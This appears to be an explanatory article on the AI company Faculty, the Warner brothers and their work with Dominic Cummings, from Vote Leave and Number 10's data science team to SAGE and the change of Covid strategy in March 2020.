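# Faculty AI, Ben Warner and Downing Street under Dominic Cummings

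## How did Faculty and the Warner brothers come to work with Dominic Cummings?

Faculty is a London artificial intelligence company that worked in 2016 for the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union and in 2020 for the National Health Service during the Covid-19 pandemic. Dominic Cummings directed Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, in 2016, and in 2020 he was chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, at 10 Downing Street (Number 10). Marc Warner, a physicist by training, co-founded Faculty and was its chief executive throughout this period. His brother Ben, also a physicist, worked at Faculty until September 2019 and joined Cummings in Number 10 that December. Newspapers have asked since 2020 whether these ties won the company public money. Faculty says they did not.

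Marc Warner founded the company in 2014 with Angie Ma and Andy Brookes. It was first called Advanced Skills Initiative and began by running a fellowship that retrained people with science doctorates as data scientists. It later traded as ASI Data Science and took the name Faculty in February 2019. It builds software that learns from a client's data, for uses such as reducing the number of sandwiches an airline throws away and spotting Islamic State propaganda videos for the Home Office. In January 2026 the consultancy Accenture agreed to buy Faculty on undisclosed terms and make Marc Warner its chief technology officer, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Under an arrangement set out on 18 September in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty leads a team of "embedded evaluators" at Anthropic,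 the American developer of the Claude models. The evaluators are outsiders with roughly an employee's access who test the models and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic is paying for the work itself but would prefer pooled or government funding.

Much of what is on record about the brothers' careers comes from the brothers themselves, who both gave written statements to the Covid Inquiry, the public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic. Marc Warner told it that he had studied physics at Imperial College London and University College London and held a research fellowship at Harvard before starting Faculty. He said the company first worked for the government in 2016. In 2019 Theresa May, then prime minister, appointed him to the AI Council, an official advisory body. Faculty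 therefore had ties to the government before Johnson and Cummings reached Number 10.

In *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (Warner, 2023), Ben Warner says he took a physics degree at Oxford and then a doctorate at University College London, where he used a scanning tunnelling microscope to study how a surface changes the magnetism of a single molecule. He stayed in research as a postdoc. In September 2015 he went to his brother's company to learn machine learning, which he meant to apply to physics, and later began working there full time. From 2016 he led a data science team. His clients included large listed companies and the government, and he helped write an official guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector.

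When the pandemic began, Ben Warner was a special adviser, a temporary civil servant who helps ministers, may give them political advice and need not be hired through open competition. He regularly attended SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which gives the government scientific advice in a crisis, and SPI-M, the SAGE subgroup that models how an epidemic will spread. Marc Warner held no government post but was a contractor for NHSX, a joint unit of the health service and the health department that dealt with digital technology. Both men already knew Cummings. Marc Warner told the inquiry that he had worked with Cummings in the past, and he included Cummings in a short list of people with whom he had "personal relationships" before the pandemic.

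### Vote Leave, 2016

The working relationship goes back at least to the 2016 referendum campaign, when Cummings hired the company, then called ASI Data Science. The Guardian, quoted in The Week's *Vote Leave’s AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m*, described the job as data modelling around the referendum. Campaigns generally use such modelling to estimate, from polls and other records, which kinds of voter are open to persuasion and where they live, so that they can decide where to spend their money.

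Published accounts disagree about the fee. Some give £70,000 and others, including Peter Geoghegan's book *Democracy for Sale* (2020), give £114,000. The authoritative source is Vote Leave's spending return, because registered campaigns had to itemise their referendum spending for the Electoral Commission, the elections regulator. Without the return, £114,000 is the better figure to use, because a missed invoice would explain a total that is too low, and it is harder to think of an innocent mistake that would add £44,000. This is an inference, and there may be a better explanation for the lower figure.

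Either sum is small compared with the £7 million that the law allowed Vote Leave to spend, and £114,000 is less than 2 per cent of that limit. But spending is a poor measure of how much the work mattered, because modelling costs far less than the advertising it guides.

Ben Warner's own part is harder to pin down because descriptions of it differ. In his inquiry statement, Warner wrote that he had worked on the campaign "as a consultant in data science" while at the company. The London School of Economics (LSE), where he has an appointment running from March 2025, calls him the "architect of the data and marketing strategy" for Vote Leave. Neither description is neutral. Warner gave his more modest account while explaining how unusual it was to make a special adviser of someone so far from party politics, and a large role in a political campaign would have been awkward to mention there. The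 LSE's description appears in a professional biography, where people seldom play down their successes.

The modest description is better supported. It comes from formal evidence to a statutory inquiry and matches what else is known: Vote Leave bought data modelling from a company, and Ben Warner was one of that company's data scientists. He may well have been the most important of them. The Sunday Times, reporting his move to Number 10 in December 2019, called him the Leave campaign's "data geek" and treated him as a key figure in its computer modelling. But modelling is narrower than strategy and different from marketing. Cummings was the campaign's director, and a line in a profile isn't enough to support the claim that a supplier's employee devised its marketing strategy.

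In May 2017, Carole Cadwalladr reported in the Observer that staff had moved between the company and Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy later at the centre of a scandal over Facebook users' data, and that the two firms had hosted events together. These links are not evidence that the company handled misused data. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, later concluded that Cambridge Analytica had not directly misused British voters' data to influence the referendum.

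### Dynamic Maps, 2018 and 2019

Faculty's relationship with Cummings continued after the referendum. In July 2020 the Guardian revealed that Dynamic Maps, a private consultancy Cummings owned, had paid Faculty almost £260,000 over 2018 and 2019, more than twice the higher figure for the Vote Leave work.

Cummings and Faculty both declined to explain the payments, The Week noted, and what the money bought is unknown. Faculty's lawyers rejected any suggestion that the company had received preferential treatment from Cummings. He entered Number 10 with Johnson only in July 2019, so for most of those two years he had no government post from which to favour Faculty. He was also Faculty's customer, since his company made the payments. On their face, the payments are evidence of a commercial relationship that continued for at least a year and a half after the campaign, but not of anything improper.

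They do make it harder to treat the two men as former colleagues who met again by chance in the pandemic. Marc Warner told the inquiry that he had worked with Cummings "in the past", but did not say on what. The phrase covers the referendum, but it could also cover paid work that was still going on the year before Covid-19 reached Britain.

The Guardian, which broke the story, had a financial tie to Faculty. Armitage (2020) reported in the Independent article *The Guardian's investment arm profits from controversial Dominic Cummings-linked data firm* that GMG Ventures, a fund belonging to the Guardian's owner, had put about £1.3 million into Faculty in 2019, in a funding round that valued the company at £80 million. GMG Ventures replied that it invests independently of the paper's editorial side, and the Guardian said that its journalism was free of commercial considerations. The paper also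 disclosed the shareholding at the foot of its critical articles. If anything, the conflict makes the reporting more credible, because the Guardian's owner stood to lose when the paper embarrassed a company whose shares the owner held.

### Hanbury Strategy and the 2019 election

Faculty has since said that it stopped doing political work in 2019. Ben Warner left that September and says he did so to work on polling at Hanbury Strategy. Neither he nor the company has publicly linked the two events, but they are consistent, because a data scientist who wanted to work on elections would by then have had to do it somewhere else.

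The move kept him among Vote Leave people. Paul Stephenson, a close ally of Cummings in the campaign, had founded Hanbury shortly after the referendum, according to *Vote Leave ally handed £580k Covid deal after Cummings ‘ordered it’* (Peat, 2021), a report on a later government contract. Within three months, Britain held a general election, on 12 December 2019. The Sunday Times reported that Cummings brought in Ben Warner to run the Conservative Party's private computer model of the result. It predicted 364 Conservative seats, and the party won 365.

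The LSE describes this as "unprecedented accuracy". The forecast was good, but a single total is a limited test. A model of this kind estimates the outcome in each of 650 constituencies and adds up the wins, so a seat wrongly given to the Conservatives cancels out one wrongly taken from them. A forecast can come within one seat overall and still be wrong about dozens of places. This one was also private, and the press reported the figure only after the votes were in. Who saw the forecast mattered more for what followed than how precise it was. If the Sunday Times is right, Cummings had just seen Ben Warner's forecast prove accurate in the election that gave Johnson his majority.

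The election work also seems inconsistent with Ben Warner's evidence. In his statement, Warner wrote that he was not a member of the Conservative Party and that "I have never had any involvement with political parties". He named Vote Leave as the exception and mentioned Hanbury, but did not mention a Conservative model. The two accounts could be reconciled if "involvement" means belonging to a party or working directly for one. Vote Leave was a cross-party campaign, and if Warner built the model as Hanbury's employee, with the party as Hanbury's client, he could have thought of himself as a technician working for a polling firm. In its ordinary sense, though, the word would cover running a party's election forecast, and a reader could not tell from the sentence that he had done so a few weeks before his appointment.

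Ben Warner started at Number 10 on 13 December, the day after the election. Cummings had suggested it and, by Warner's account, thought the office needed more expertise in "digital, data and analysis".

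## What did Ben Warner do in Number 10?

Cummings had wanted that expertise at the centre of government for years. After a spell at the Department for Education, he wrote on his blog in 2014 that the civil service needed "data-driven intelligence", better technology and people clever enough to use both. Writing as a civil servant, Farrell conceded in *Assorted Weirdos* that many colleagues would recognise the failings Cummings described. On 2 January 2020 Cummings published a post inviting "data scientists, project managers, policy experts, assorted weirdos" to work in Downing Street. In *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry*, Cummings (2023) calls that post the start of 10DS, the data science team that Ben Warner set up in Number 10 later that year.

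Some of the changes Cummings wanted were basic. By his account, Number 10 staff could not edit a shared document on their own system, so they emailed attachments to each other or used private Gmail accounts, even for the prime minister's statements on Covid. His larger plan was to change how the centre controlled the rest of government. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020) drew on interviews with 17 contractors, former government employees and members of Cummings's team. They described a unit in Number 10 that would watch departments' data in real time, find the ones doing badly and use the results to make policy. Warner was to join up records that departments kept separately. He wanted a single system covering each household's education, income, benefits, migration status, crime records and health, much like one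 New Zealand had already built.

The Bureau published its article a week after Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020, and concluded that he had failed. NHS Test and Trace, the national contact-tracing service, had temporarily lost more than 10,000 cases that autumn because it kept them in Excel spreadsheets, and Number 10 had received an explicit warning about Excel months before. Several technical leaders had refused to work for the government. The Bureau thought the only tangible result of the January post was that two men with unacceptable opinions were hired and quickly fired. That is too harsh if Cummings is right that James Phillips, a neuroscientist who helped him push for rapid Covid tests, also answered the post. The spreadsheet failure is harder to excuse, because the government had talked so much about data.

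Tennison (2020) noticed at the start that the planned team had no roles for coordinating departments or helping them to change, and thought it looked insular. Haddon argued in *Reforming the civil service needs more than a smart Dominic Cummings blogpost* that building a new team in Number 10 was far easier than lasting reform of the civil service. Warner's experience supports both criticisms, because he could often see what was wrong with another department's work but had no power to make anyone fix it.

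### The terms of his appointment

The limits on his power came partly from the kind of job he held. Warner acknowledged that a special adviser's post was an odd fit for someone outside party politics. He said the main reason for using it was that Number 10 could appoint a special adviser quickly and easily. The post also meant that he reported directly to Cummings and could work across departments. He was also meant to improve Number 10's use of polling, but the pandemic pushed that plan aside. The plan makes his appointment a little less odd than he suggests, since reading polls for a prime minister is ordinary work for a political adviser.

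The civil service did find it odd, and in about mid-February 2020 officials tried to change his status to "expert adviser". Warner objected because the move would change his pay and nobody could tell him the new figure. He stayed a special adviser until he left. He says he learned only in early 2021, from dealings with human resources staff, that his formal title was "Chief Adviser to the Prime Minister on Digital and Data". He never used the title in Number 10, but interviewers now do. Kay-McClean, in *How I work*, introduces him as a former chief adviser on digital and data.

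Warner's title gave him no formal authority. Cummings says that no official reported even to the prime minister's chief of staff, who had to work through "requests" and "suggestions". Warner (2025), in *Second Witness Statement of Ben Warner*, says he had no "levers" over the Treasury and could only influence and advise. One way round this was to work through people who did have authority, so he instigated a data steering group chaired by Alex Chisholm, a senior civil servant, with the Treasury minister Steve Barclay as a member. Barclay oversaw the government's spending review, so he could help with money as well as advice.

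### HS2 and the missing analysts

Warner spent much of January 2020 on High Speed Two (HS2), the planned railway from London to the Midlands and the north of England. Johnson had to decide whether to go ahead with it. Warner worked with Number 10's transport policy team and checked whether the analysis in the prime minister's papers was good enough.

Cummings gives the example of a Department for Transport chart on which demand rose along a smooth exponential curve. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government, had approved it for Johnson to see. Warner wrote on it "this is a bullshit line". A constant percentage growth rate produces a curve of this shape, which can be a fair approximation over a few years but not over a long period. If demand grew by 3 per cent a year, for example, it would double in about 23 years and be eight times as high after 70, so a sensible long-term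 forecast should have growth slow at some point.

Warner's objection was reasonable, but he was checking the papers for Cummings, who was trying hard to cancel HS2 and spend the money on other things. The Treasury expected the railway to cost £35 billion to £40 billion in that parliament. Johnson approved it anyway in February 2020.

Warner checked other people's charts because Number 10 had nobody else to do it. He says that when he arrived, it had science and technology policy officials and an ordinary IT department, but no analysts and no one who could build a data tool. He thought the Treasury and the Cabinet Office were little better. Cummings agrees about both, and says Stephen Aldridge, who ran analysis for the new Covid Taskforce, told him the Cabinet Office had "no analytical capability". Cummings is hardly an independent witness, since he had hired Warner to fill the gap.

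There were skilled people nearby, however. In March 2020 Warner borrowed Ben Henshall from the Prime Minister's Implementation Unit, and Henshall stayed with him for the rest of his time in government. Warner accepts that the civil service as a whole may have had enough analysts during the pandemic, but he thought the centre could not easily find them or move them to the most urgent work.

### Dashboards and the infection survey

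In the first weeks of the pandemic, the centre of government also lacked usable figures. Cummings recalls Simon Stevens, the head of the NHS in England, reading the latest numbers from a scrap of paper. Cummings would copy them onto a whiteboard and double them repeatedly on his phone to show how soon hospitals would be full.

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team for emergencies, then replaced its PowerPoint slides with an interactive dashboard. Warner says the dashboard drew on Google spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. He thought this was a good way to start quickly, but wanted something that would let teams across government run their own analysis. In an email of 15 May he proposed putting a product manager in charge to work out what users needed. In his view the dashboard never developed much beyond the basic version.

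Cummings is more enthusiastic, describing a "live dashboard" that was a "huge improvement". He says that Faculty and a group of officials worked with Warner to build it and the team behind it. He and Warner may be describing different products, or the same one at different times. If it was the same one, it is striking that Warner's account leaves out Faculty, his former employer. Number 10 also did not get all the data it wanted. The Bureau reported that Stevens resisted feeding detailed NHS performance figures into Downing Street, which ended up with a simplified version.

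The infection survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) was a clearer success. Early in the pandemic the government could count only the cases its tests found, so the count could rise as testing expanded, even while infections fell. Testing a random sample of the population avoids this problem. Warner believes he suggested the idea to the ministers' Covid strategy meeting, which asked SAGE to pursue it. Public Health England, then responsible for disease control, was hesitant, and Ian Diamond, the head of the ONS, took on the project. At a design meeting on 17 April, Warner argued for the largest possible sample.

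Cummings's messages show that Number 10 had the idea earlier. On 19 March he texted Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, proposing to use a fifth of the country's roughly 5,000 daily tests for ten days to test 10,000 people at random. Vallance agreed it would be valuable, but there were too few tests to do it then. Cummings says the proposal came out of discussions with Warner, and that Warner suggested the ONS. The text is good evidence of the date but doesn't establish whose idea it was. Still, Cummings gives Warner more credit than Warner claims for himself, which is some reason to believe Warner played a real part.

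The argument for a large sample was sound. If 1 per cent of people are infected, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 of them, enough for a decent estimate. By early August 2020 the survey estimate was about 1 in 2,000, so the same sample would contain about five. A larger survey could detect the rise that followed, and Warner recorded the latest figure as about 1 in 500 in his notes from 24 September. He calls the survey the "gold standard globally" and thinks Britain was the only country with a robust estimate at any point in time. Other countries also ran random surveys, including Austria in April 2020, so the better case for the ONS survey is that it was large and repeated.

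### The Joint Biosecurity Centre and the contact-tracing app

The survey measured how many people had the virus but not where they were catching it. Warner wanted the Joint Biosecurity Centre, which the government set up in spring 2020 to monitor outbreaks, to find out. Ordinary contact tracing finds the people a patient may have infected. Warner wanted the centre to trace backwards as well, to the school or workplace where the patient caught the virus, so that officials could close one building instead of restricting a whole town. He also wanted to keep the centre out of the test-and-trace team, which would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

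Warner says the centre's planners were copying the body that sets Britain's terrorism threat levels. Their slides were about combining national data and setting a Covid alert level. On 14 May a colleague, Ollie Munn, circulated slides that he and Warner had written on three ways to detect a local outbreak. Nine days later Warner wrote that "the current plan seems nuts", because it relied on systems that had already failed. He offered to help design the centre's systems but found its staff reluctant to involve him. He put this down partly to weak technical leadership and partly to the awkwardness of a Number 10 special adviser working inside the health department.

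Others shared his objections at the time. Vallance wrote of the proposals, "This isn't a plan", and Warner passed his remarks on to Cummings. Cummings, too, says that Number 10 tried and failed to get backward tracing, and he blames the Cabinet Office for giving the centre poor instructions. Clare Gardiner, who took over the centre in June, agreed with many of the criticisms, according to Warner, but asked for time and struggled to recruit people with the right skills. He says the government still could not see what was happening locally when infections rose in August. It is less certain that his version would have worked. Cummings points to East Asian countries that traced infections with mobile phone records, credit card data and CCTV, and many people in Britain would have objected to those methods.

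On 23 September Warner wrote in an email that the centre "is and continues to be a failure", and criticised the testing strategy team and its consultants. He sent it to Cummings, Chisholm, Simon Case (by then cabinet secretary and head of the civil service) and Marc Warner. Marc sat on the government's AI Council, and the email was a reply about a Royal Society letter on data, which may explain why he was included. Even so, the head of a company that sold data services to the government received a frank internal assessment of officials and another supplier.

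Warner's complaint about the contact-tracing app was similar. NHSX, also a Faculty client, was building an app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other. Warner supported the project, but says the team had not worked out how to measure whether the app worked, even as it prepared a trial on the Isle of Wight. In April Apple and Google announced a rival system that kept no central record and barred apps from collecting location data. NHSX stayed with its own design, and Number 10 suggested a second team build a "Plan B" app on the Apple and Google system.

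By June, Warner and his colleagues were worried about delays and how badly the NHSX app ran on older phones. In July he proposed a different app that would use GPS to record where people had been and so reveal where infections clustered. The government did not adopt it and released the Plan B version in September. Warner thought the lack of location data was a serious weakness. But these apps help only if many people install them, and some who would accept a private warning on their phone would have refused to let the state track their movements.

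### 10DS

Warner had moved away from the daily Covid response by then. In about May 2020 he and Cummings agreed that he should concentrate on the government's wider use of data and on building 10DS. The "DS" stood for both "Downing Street" and "data science". The team began with people borrowed from the Prime Minister's Implementation Unit and the ONS, some special advisers, and people on secondment. Its members often worked inside other teams. Henshall helped the Civil Contingencies Secretariat with its dashboard, and Catherine Cutts, a data scientist from the private sector, joined the analysts at the Covid Taskforce.

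In early June Warner concluded that 10DS needed a civil servant in charge. He thought that he could do the job himself, but that officials would not rely on the team or expect it to last if a special adviser ran it. Number 10 advertised the post in July at £135,000 a year, and Guido Fawkes (2021), a political blog, quoted the advert's plan for data engineers, data scientists, a "skunkworks" and a unit for deeper analysis. Lloyd, in *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves*, criticised the plan as the latest example of the government "talking the talk on data". Laura Gilbert got the job in September. Warner then left her to run 10DS so that she could follow her own plan for it.

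That decision looks like his best. Special advisers normally leave with the minister who appointed them, but Gilbert stayed until January 2025, under four prime ministers. The University of Cambridge's *Dr Laura Gilbert CBE* describes a training programme for officials called Evidence House and teams that did fast modelling for policymakers. In 2023 she created the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team that builds AI tools for public services, according to OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert*. Most of the praise for 10DS comes from people who built or ran it, so its survival is better evidence of its value.

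In January 2025, the month Gilbert left Downing Street, the incubator that had grown up around 10DS merged with three other bodies into a new Government Digital Service, according to the official page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*. The merger did not include 10DS, but it moved the incubator from the centre of government to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In an interview for Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, Warner called moving the digital service there a mistake and said the government had not built enough on the success of 10DS. He was prouder of the Number 10 Innovation Fellowship, which had grown from a pilot of about eight people. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and "scattered responsibility for technology policy across government" (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

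### Departure

After Cummings left, Warner reported to Dan Rosenfield, Johnson's new chief of staff, and still had mixed success. In January 2021 Number 10 asked for a "toy model", a simple simulation of the pandemic into which ministers could put their own assumptions. Warner thought it would mislead them, but the Joint Biosecurity Centre built it anyway. Angela McLean, a government scientist who had checked the model, then complained that the Treasury had altered it. Warner had more influence on the app that showed whether someone had been vaccinated or tested. In April he helped organise a session where people from outside the project pointed out how long it would take to scan everyone's code, and the developers added a simple green tick.

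Warner left on 18 May 2021, six months after Cummings. He says he had achieved most of his initial goals and that by staying he would have become "a friction or a crutch" to the people he had helped bring in. His claim to have achieved most of his goals is fair for 10DS but too generous for the wider programme, because he also told the inquiry that most of his attempts to improve data sharing across government did not have the effect he wanted.

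He later co-founded Electric Twin with Alex Cooper, who had run mass testing at the health department. The company builds AI models that predict how groups of people would answer survey questions. Simon Case has joined its board.

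## What part did the brothers play at SAGE and in the change of strategy of March 2020?

Before he turned to 10DS, Ben Warner spent much of February and March 2020 with the government's scientific advisers. He attended SAGE meetings from 13 February until he left Number 10. His brother Marc remembers attending once, on 18 March. Between 13 February and 18 March, the government began to abandon its plan for the epidemic, and both brothers argued for the change.

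### Two kinds of attendance

On 12 February Ben Warner watched ministers rehearse for a pandemic in an exercise called Nimbus. He says that as they walked out he suggested to Patrick Vallance that he himself attend SAGE, and Vallance thought it a good idea. Cummings says he sent Warner. Both accounts may be right, since Warner worked for Cummings. Warner attended as an observer the next day and went to almost every meeting after that. He says he spoke very rarely, "maybe ten times over the 18 months", although he was there for only 15 months.

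That count leaves out most of his contact with the scientists. By his own account he usually spoke to them privately, to check his understanding, ask for ideas or try to solve problems such as missing data. Nobody took minutes of these conversations. He relied most on Vallance, Angela McLean, John Edmunds of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, and Jeremy Farrar, the head of the Wellcome Trust.

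*SAGE 22 minutes* (2020), the record of the meeting on 2 April, lists Warner among the observers and officials, separately from the scientific experts. The published minutes for 3 March do not list him, but he had that meeting in his calendar, received its papers and has notes that he believes he took there, beginning with remarks by "JVT", presumably Jonathan Van-Tam, then deputy chief medical officer. He probably attended, so the published lists cannot be relied on as a complete record of who was present.

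Marc Warner says he went to the meeting to find out what data senior decision makers would find useful, so that Faculty could include it in the systems it was building for the NHS, and that he gave no substantive advice. His contract with NHSX had first brought him into government meetings, but Cummings invited him to this one, along with Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The mathematician Tim Gowers dialled in. Cummings told the cabinet secretary the same day that he had got Hassabis and Gowers to look at the advice Number 10 was getting. He recalls Hassabis urging a move to lockdown as soon as possible, and attributes nothing to Marc. Marc's description of what he did there may well be accurate, though Cummings probably wanted him there for more than working out what data was needed.

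Other Faculty staff took part regularly in SPI-M from early April. Unlike Ben, who was an observer, they were contributing evidence. Some of the hospital forecasts that Faculty helped the NHS produce went to the group, and Marc thinks it combined them with many others. Vallance (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance*, told the inquiry that SAGE had little access to private-sector modelling unless it was already public. He was presumably counting these forecasts as the NHS's own.

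### The disclosure of April 2020

The public learned about the advisers on 24 April 2020, when the Guardian published "Revealed: Cummings is on secret scientific advisory group for Covid-19". Working from a leaked list, it reported that Cummings and Ben Warner were among 23 people at the SAGE meeting of 23 March, the day Johnson announced the lockdown. Ben was still working from home after isolating that week, so he probably joined by phone. Owl (2020), a Devon blogger who reposted the article, thought it explained why the government had kept the membership secret.

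The New Statesman's *Cummings revealed to be on secret coronavirus advisory group* (2020) reported that David King, a former chief scientific adviser, was "shocked" and said scientific advice should be free of political bias. Two SAGE attendees also complained anonymously to the Guardian, and one said Cummings's interventions had sometimes influenced a process meant to be impartial. Research Professional News' *Outrage as PM’s adviser outed as science advisory group attendee* described surprise and confusion among researchers, and pointed to Cummings's political role and lack of scientific training. These complaints were chiefly about Cummings. Ben Warner had scientific training, though not in epidemiology, and held the same kind of political post.

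Downing Street replied that neither man was a member. It said they attended to understand the scientific debate, and occasionally asked questions or offered help when scientists mentioned problems in Whitehall. *Independent SAGE and their continued quest for transparency*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, turns this into a claim that they "did not participate", which is harder to defend.

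Vallance has since described departmental officials listening to SAGE as "well established, helpful and welcomed", although he was writing about a Treasury economist, not a special adviser. He also thinks the government should have published SAGE's membership and minutes before May 2020, and says he pushed for it. According to the BMJ's report *Covid-19* (2020), he assured journalists on 27 April 2020 that at least four people from Public Health England attended every meeting, but public health specialists did not accept this was enough.

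Ben Warner told the inquiry that he still thinks he was right to attend, because he needed to fully understand the advice and the evidence behind it. It is hard to see how he could have explained the science to a prime minister without hearing it. A supplier's presence raises a different concern, because a company that hears what decision makers want can then build it for them. Marc says that gathering those requirements was the job, that Faculty's commercial work was only for the NHS, and that he had told officials Ben was his brother.

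### Mitigation and suppression

In those weeks the scientists were discussing a choice between two ways of handling an epidemic. Ben Warner defines mitigation as slowing the spread of a disease without necessarily stopping it, and suppression as reversing its growth and holding infections at a low level. The two differ in their effect on R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Under mitigation, R stays above 1 until enough people have caught the disease and become immune for the epidemic to shrink by itself. This produces a single peak, lower and later than it would otherwise be. Under suppression, restrictions push R below 1 straight away, but most people remain susceptible, so infections can rise again when the restrictions end.

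In early March the government's plan was to "contain, delay, mitigate". The Nimbus papers had already assumed a single peak and 840,000 deaths over 16 weeks. Officials and scientists had several reasons for not suppressing the virus: they expected no vaccine that year, many doubted the public would tolerate a lockdown for long, and they feared a worse second peak in winter, when hospitals are busiest. Vallance says SAGE thought it a "near certainty" that later waves would be bad if a country suppressed the first one and then relaxed its measures.

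### 7 to 12 March

The fullest inside accounts of the days that followed come from the two brothers and Cummings, friends and allies who wrote them in 2023. Marc Warner had deleted his WhatsApp messages, in line, he says, with the data rules of the NHS and other clients. Cummings deleted some chats after hackers targeted his phone in 2021, but first took screenshots of those he thought crucial. Number 10 could not recover Ben Warner's emails with Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist, and Ben warns that his notebooks mix what people said with his own thoughts. Marc says the account Cummings gave MPs in May 2021 matches his memory, but he could have read it before writing his own. The surviving emails, texts and photographs, with their times and dates, are therefore better evidence than the agreement of the three men.

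On Saturday 7 March Marc Warner rang Vallance to ask what he needed from the NHS data. Vallance explained the wider plan, and Marc texted Cummings that his "spidey sense was tingling" about the decision not to suppress the virus. Over the weekend Marc wrote slides, at first to brief his own staff, and then sent them to Ben and to Matthew Gould, the head of NHSX. In them he warned that at its peak the epidemic would completely overwhelm the NHS. He had compared the number of people who would need hospital, at least 200,000, with the number of beds, about 100,000.

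The comparison is rough. If 200,000 was the total for the whole epidemic, those patients would not all have been in hospital at once. If it was the number on the worst day, the slides understated the problem, because other patients already filled most of the beds. Whitehall had better figures that weekend. Ben's notes from a Cabinet Office meeting on 8 March include a new health department estimate that 90,000 beds, apparently for intensive care, would be needed at the peak, nearly 13 times the 7,000 available. Officials had figures showing that the plan would not work, but were still working on how to announce the move from "contain" to "delay". Ben complained to Cummings the same day that they were confusing a communication framework with a decision.

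In his slides, Marc also questioned the reasoning behind the plan. If a vaccine came sooner than everyone assumed, people could become immune without catching the disease, so it would make sense to hold infections down until it arrived. He had no special knowledge of vaccines, but he was right to treat the arrival date as an assumption.

Some time between 8 and 10 March the brothers agreed that Ben should phone Ferguson. Marc thinks Ben asked Ferguson to model measures strong enough to keep demand within what the NHS could manage. Ben remembers deciding to call but not the call itself. He has a paper copy of the email Ferguson sent afterwards, on 10 March, forecasting 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day at the peak. Ferguson said that Imperial now regarded the government's reasonable worst case as its best estimate.

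Ferguson, who was not yet advising suppression, wrote that the plan had a rational basis if Johnson and his ministers understood what was coming and still wanted to go ahead. The worst outcome, in his view, would be to start with mitigation, find the deaths unacceptable and change course in the middle of the crisis. Ben recalls McLean making the same argument at SAGE, probably that day, and asking whether ministers had understood it. Ben told Ferguson he would keep raising the point in Number 10.

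At 8.24 on the morning of Thursday 12 March, Marc texted Cummings: "This is a code red emergency, and it's clear the system's fucked it". Marc could no longer find the message when he wrote his statement, but he remembered it almost word for word, which makes the rest of his account somewhat more credible. Later that day Mark Sedwill, then cabinet secretary, suggested that Johnson explain the plan by comparing it to chickenpox parties, where parents let their children catch the disease early. Cummings recalls Ben replying that chickenpox was not spreading exponentially and killing thousands of people, but Ben remembers telling Sedwill that such parties would not be appropriate.

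### 13 and 14 March

On the afternoon of Friday 13 March, Ben Warner began a paper arguing for a change of strategy. He started from SAGE's worst-case assumption that 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus and 1 per cent of those infected would die. In a country of about 67 million, that means roughly 54 million infections and 540,000 deaths.

Warner argued that the death rate would not stay at 1 per cent. That figure assumed that patients who needed treatment would get it, but the hospitals would be full long before the peak. People with survivable cases of Covid would then die, as would people with heart attacks and strokes. He and Cummings assumed that the death rate would double once the hospitals were full. If half of all infections came after that point, Covid deaths alone would rise to about 800,000. The doubling was a rule of thumb, but 1 per cent was clearly too low.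 Warner emailed Ferguson to ask whether the models allowed for this jump, and recalls Ferguson agreeing with him, though he has no written reply.

SAGE met the same day, with papers mainly about public gatherings. According to its minutes, the modellers' data were five to seven days behind, so the country had more cases than SAGE had thought. Warner believes he then asked whether the proposed measures were enough. He says this started a discussion in which Farrar, Ferguson and Edmunds insisted they were not. Point 19 of the minutes is a warning that the measures might need "more intensive actions to enable the NHS to cope". Warner says point 20 was a request for SPI-M to investigate.

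Vallance does not mention the question in his account of the meeting, so the claim that it came from Warner rests on Warner's memory. Vallance does confirm the mood, and Farrar emailed him the next day to ask whether the minutes conveyed the urgency that had been "palpable at the meeting".

If Warner's memory is right, he was doing more than observing, because he had already begun writing a paper arguing that the strategy was wrong and asked the question to test that view. An adviser from Number 10 cannot ask such a question neutrally, because the scientists may take it as a hint about what the prime minister wants to hear. But Johnson's policy was still mitigation, so Warner was inviting them to criticise it, and the three who did were senior researchers who did not need his encouragement. The question was useful, but describing him only as an observer was a problem because it left outsiders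 unable to judge his influence.

That evening he took his argument to Cummings and two of Johnson's officials in the prime minister's office. A photograph taken at 8.09 p.m. shows their whiteboard, on which Warner had drawn three curves. The first showed an epidemic with no restrictions. The second, the government's plan, was flatter but still rose far above what the NHS could treat. The third, "Plan B", fluctuated below that level, with a lockdown if necessary. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, came in during the conversation and, Cummings says, told them that the country was heading for disaster. Cummings and Ben then had dinner with Marc and Laura Pimpin, an epidemiologist, and decided to brief Johnson the next day.

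On Saturday morning the brothers and Pimpin wrote a short paper setting out how, even with the best combination of measures under consideration, the NHS would run out of beds within a month and be 200,000 short at the peak. They hardly used it; instead, Cummings wheeled a second whiteboard into Johnson's study. He kept out Matt Hancock, the health secretary, because he did not trust Hancock's judgement.

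Everyone agrees that Ben and Cummings did most of the talking. Marc Warner says he was there to answer questions about data and said almost nothing, and Ben does not think Marc spoke at all. Cummings says that Marc contributed, though he cannot remember what, and that the whiteboard was in Marc's handwriting. The following day Cummings texted Johnson about the plan "which the Warners talked you through yesterday". A text sent within a day deserves more weight than a recollection three years later, and this one suggests that Marc had a larger part in making the case than he remembers, though Cummings may have been sharing the credit loosely.

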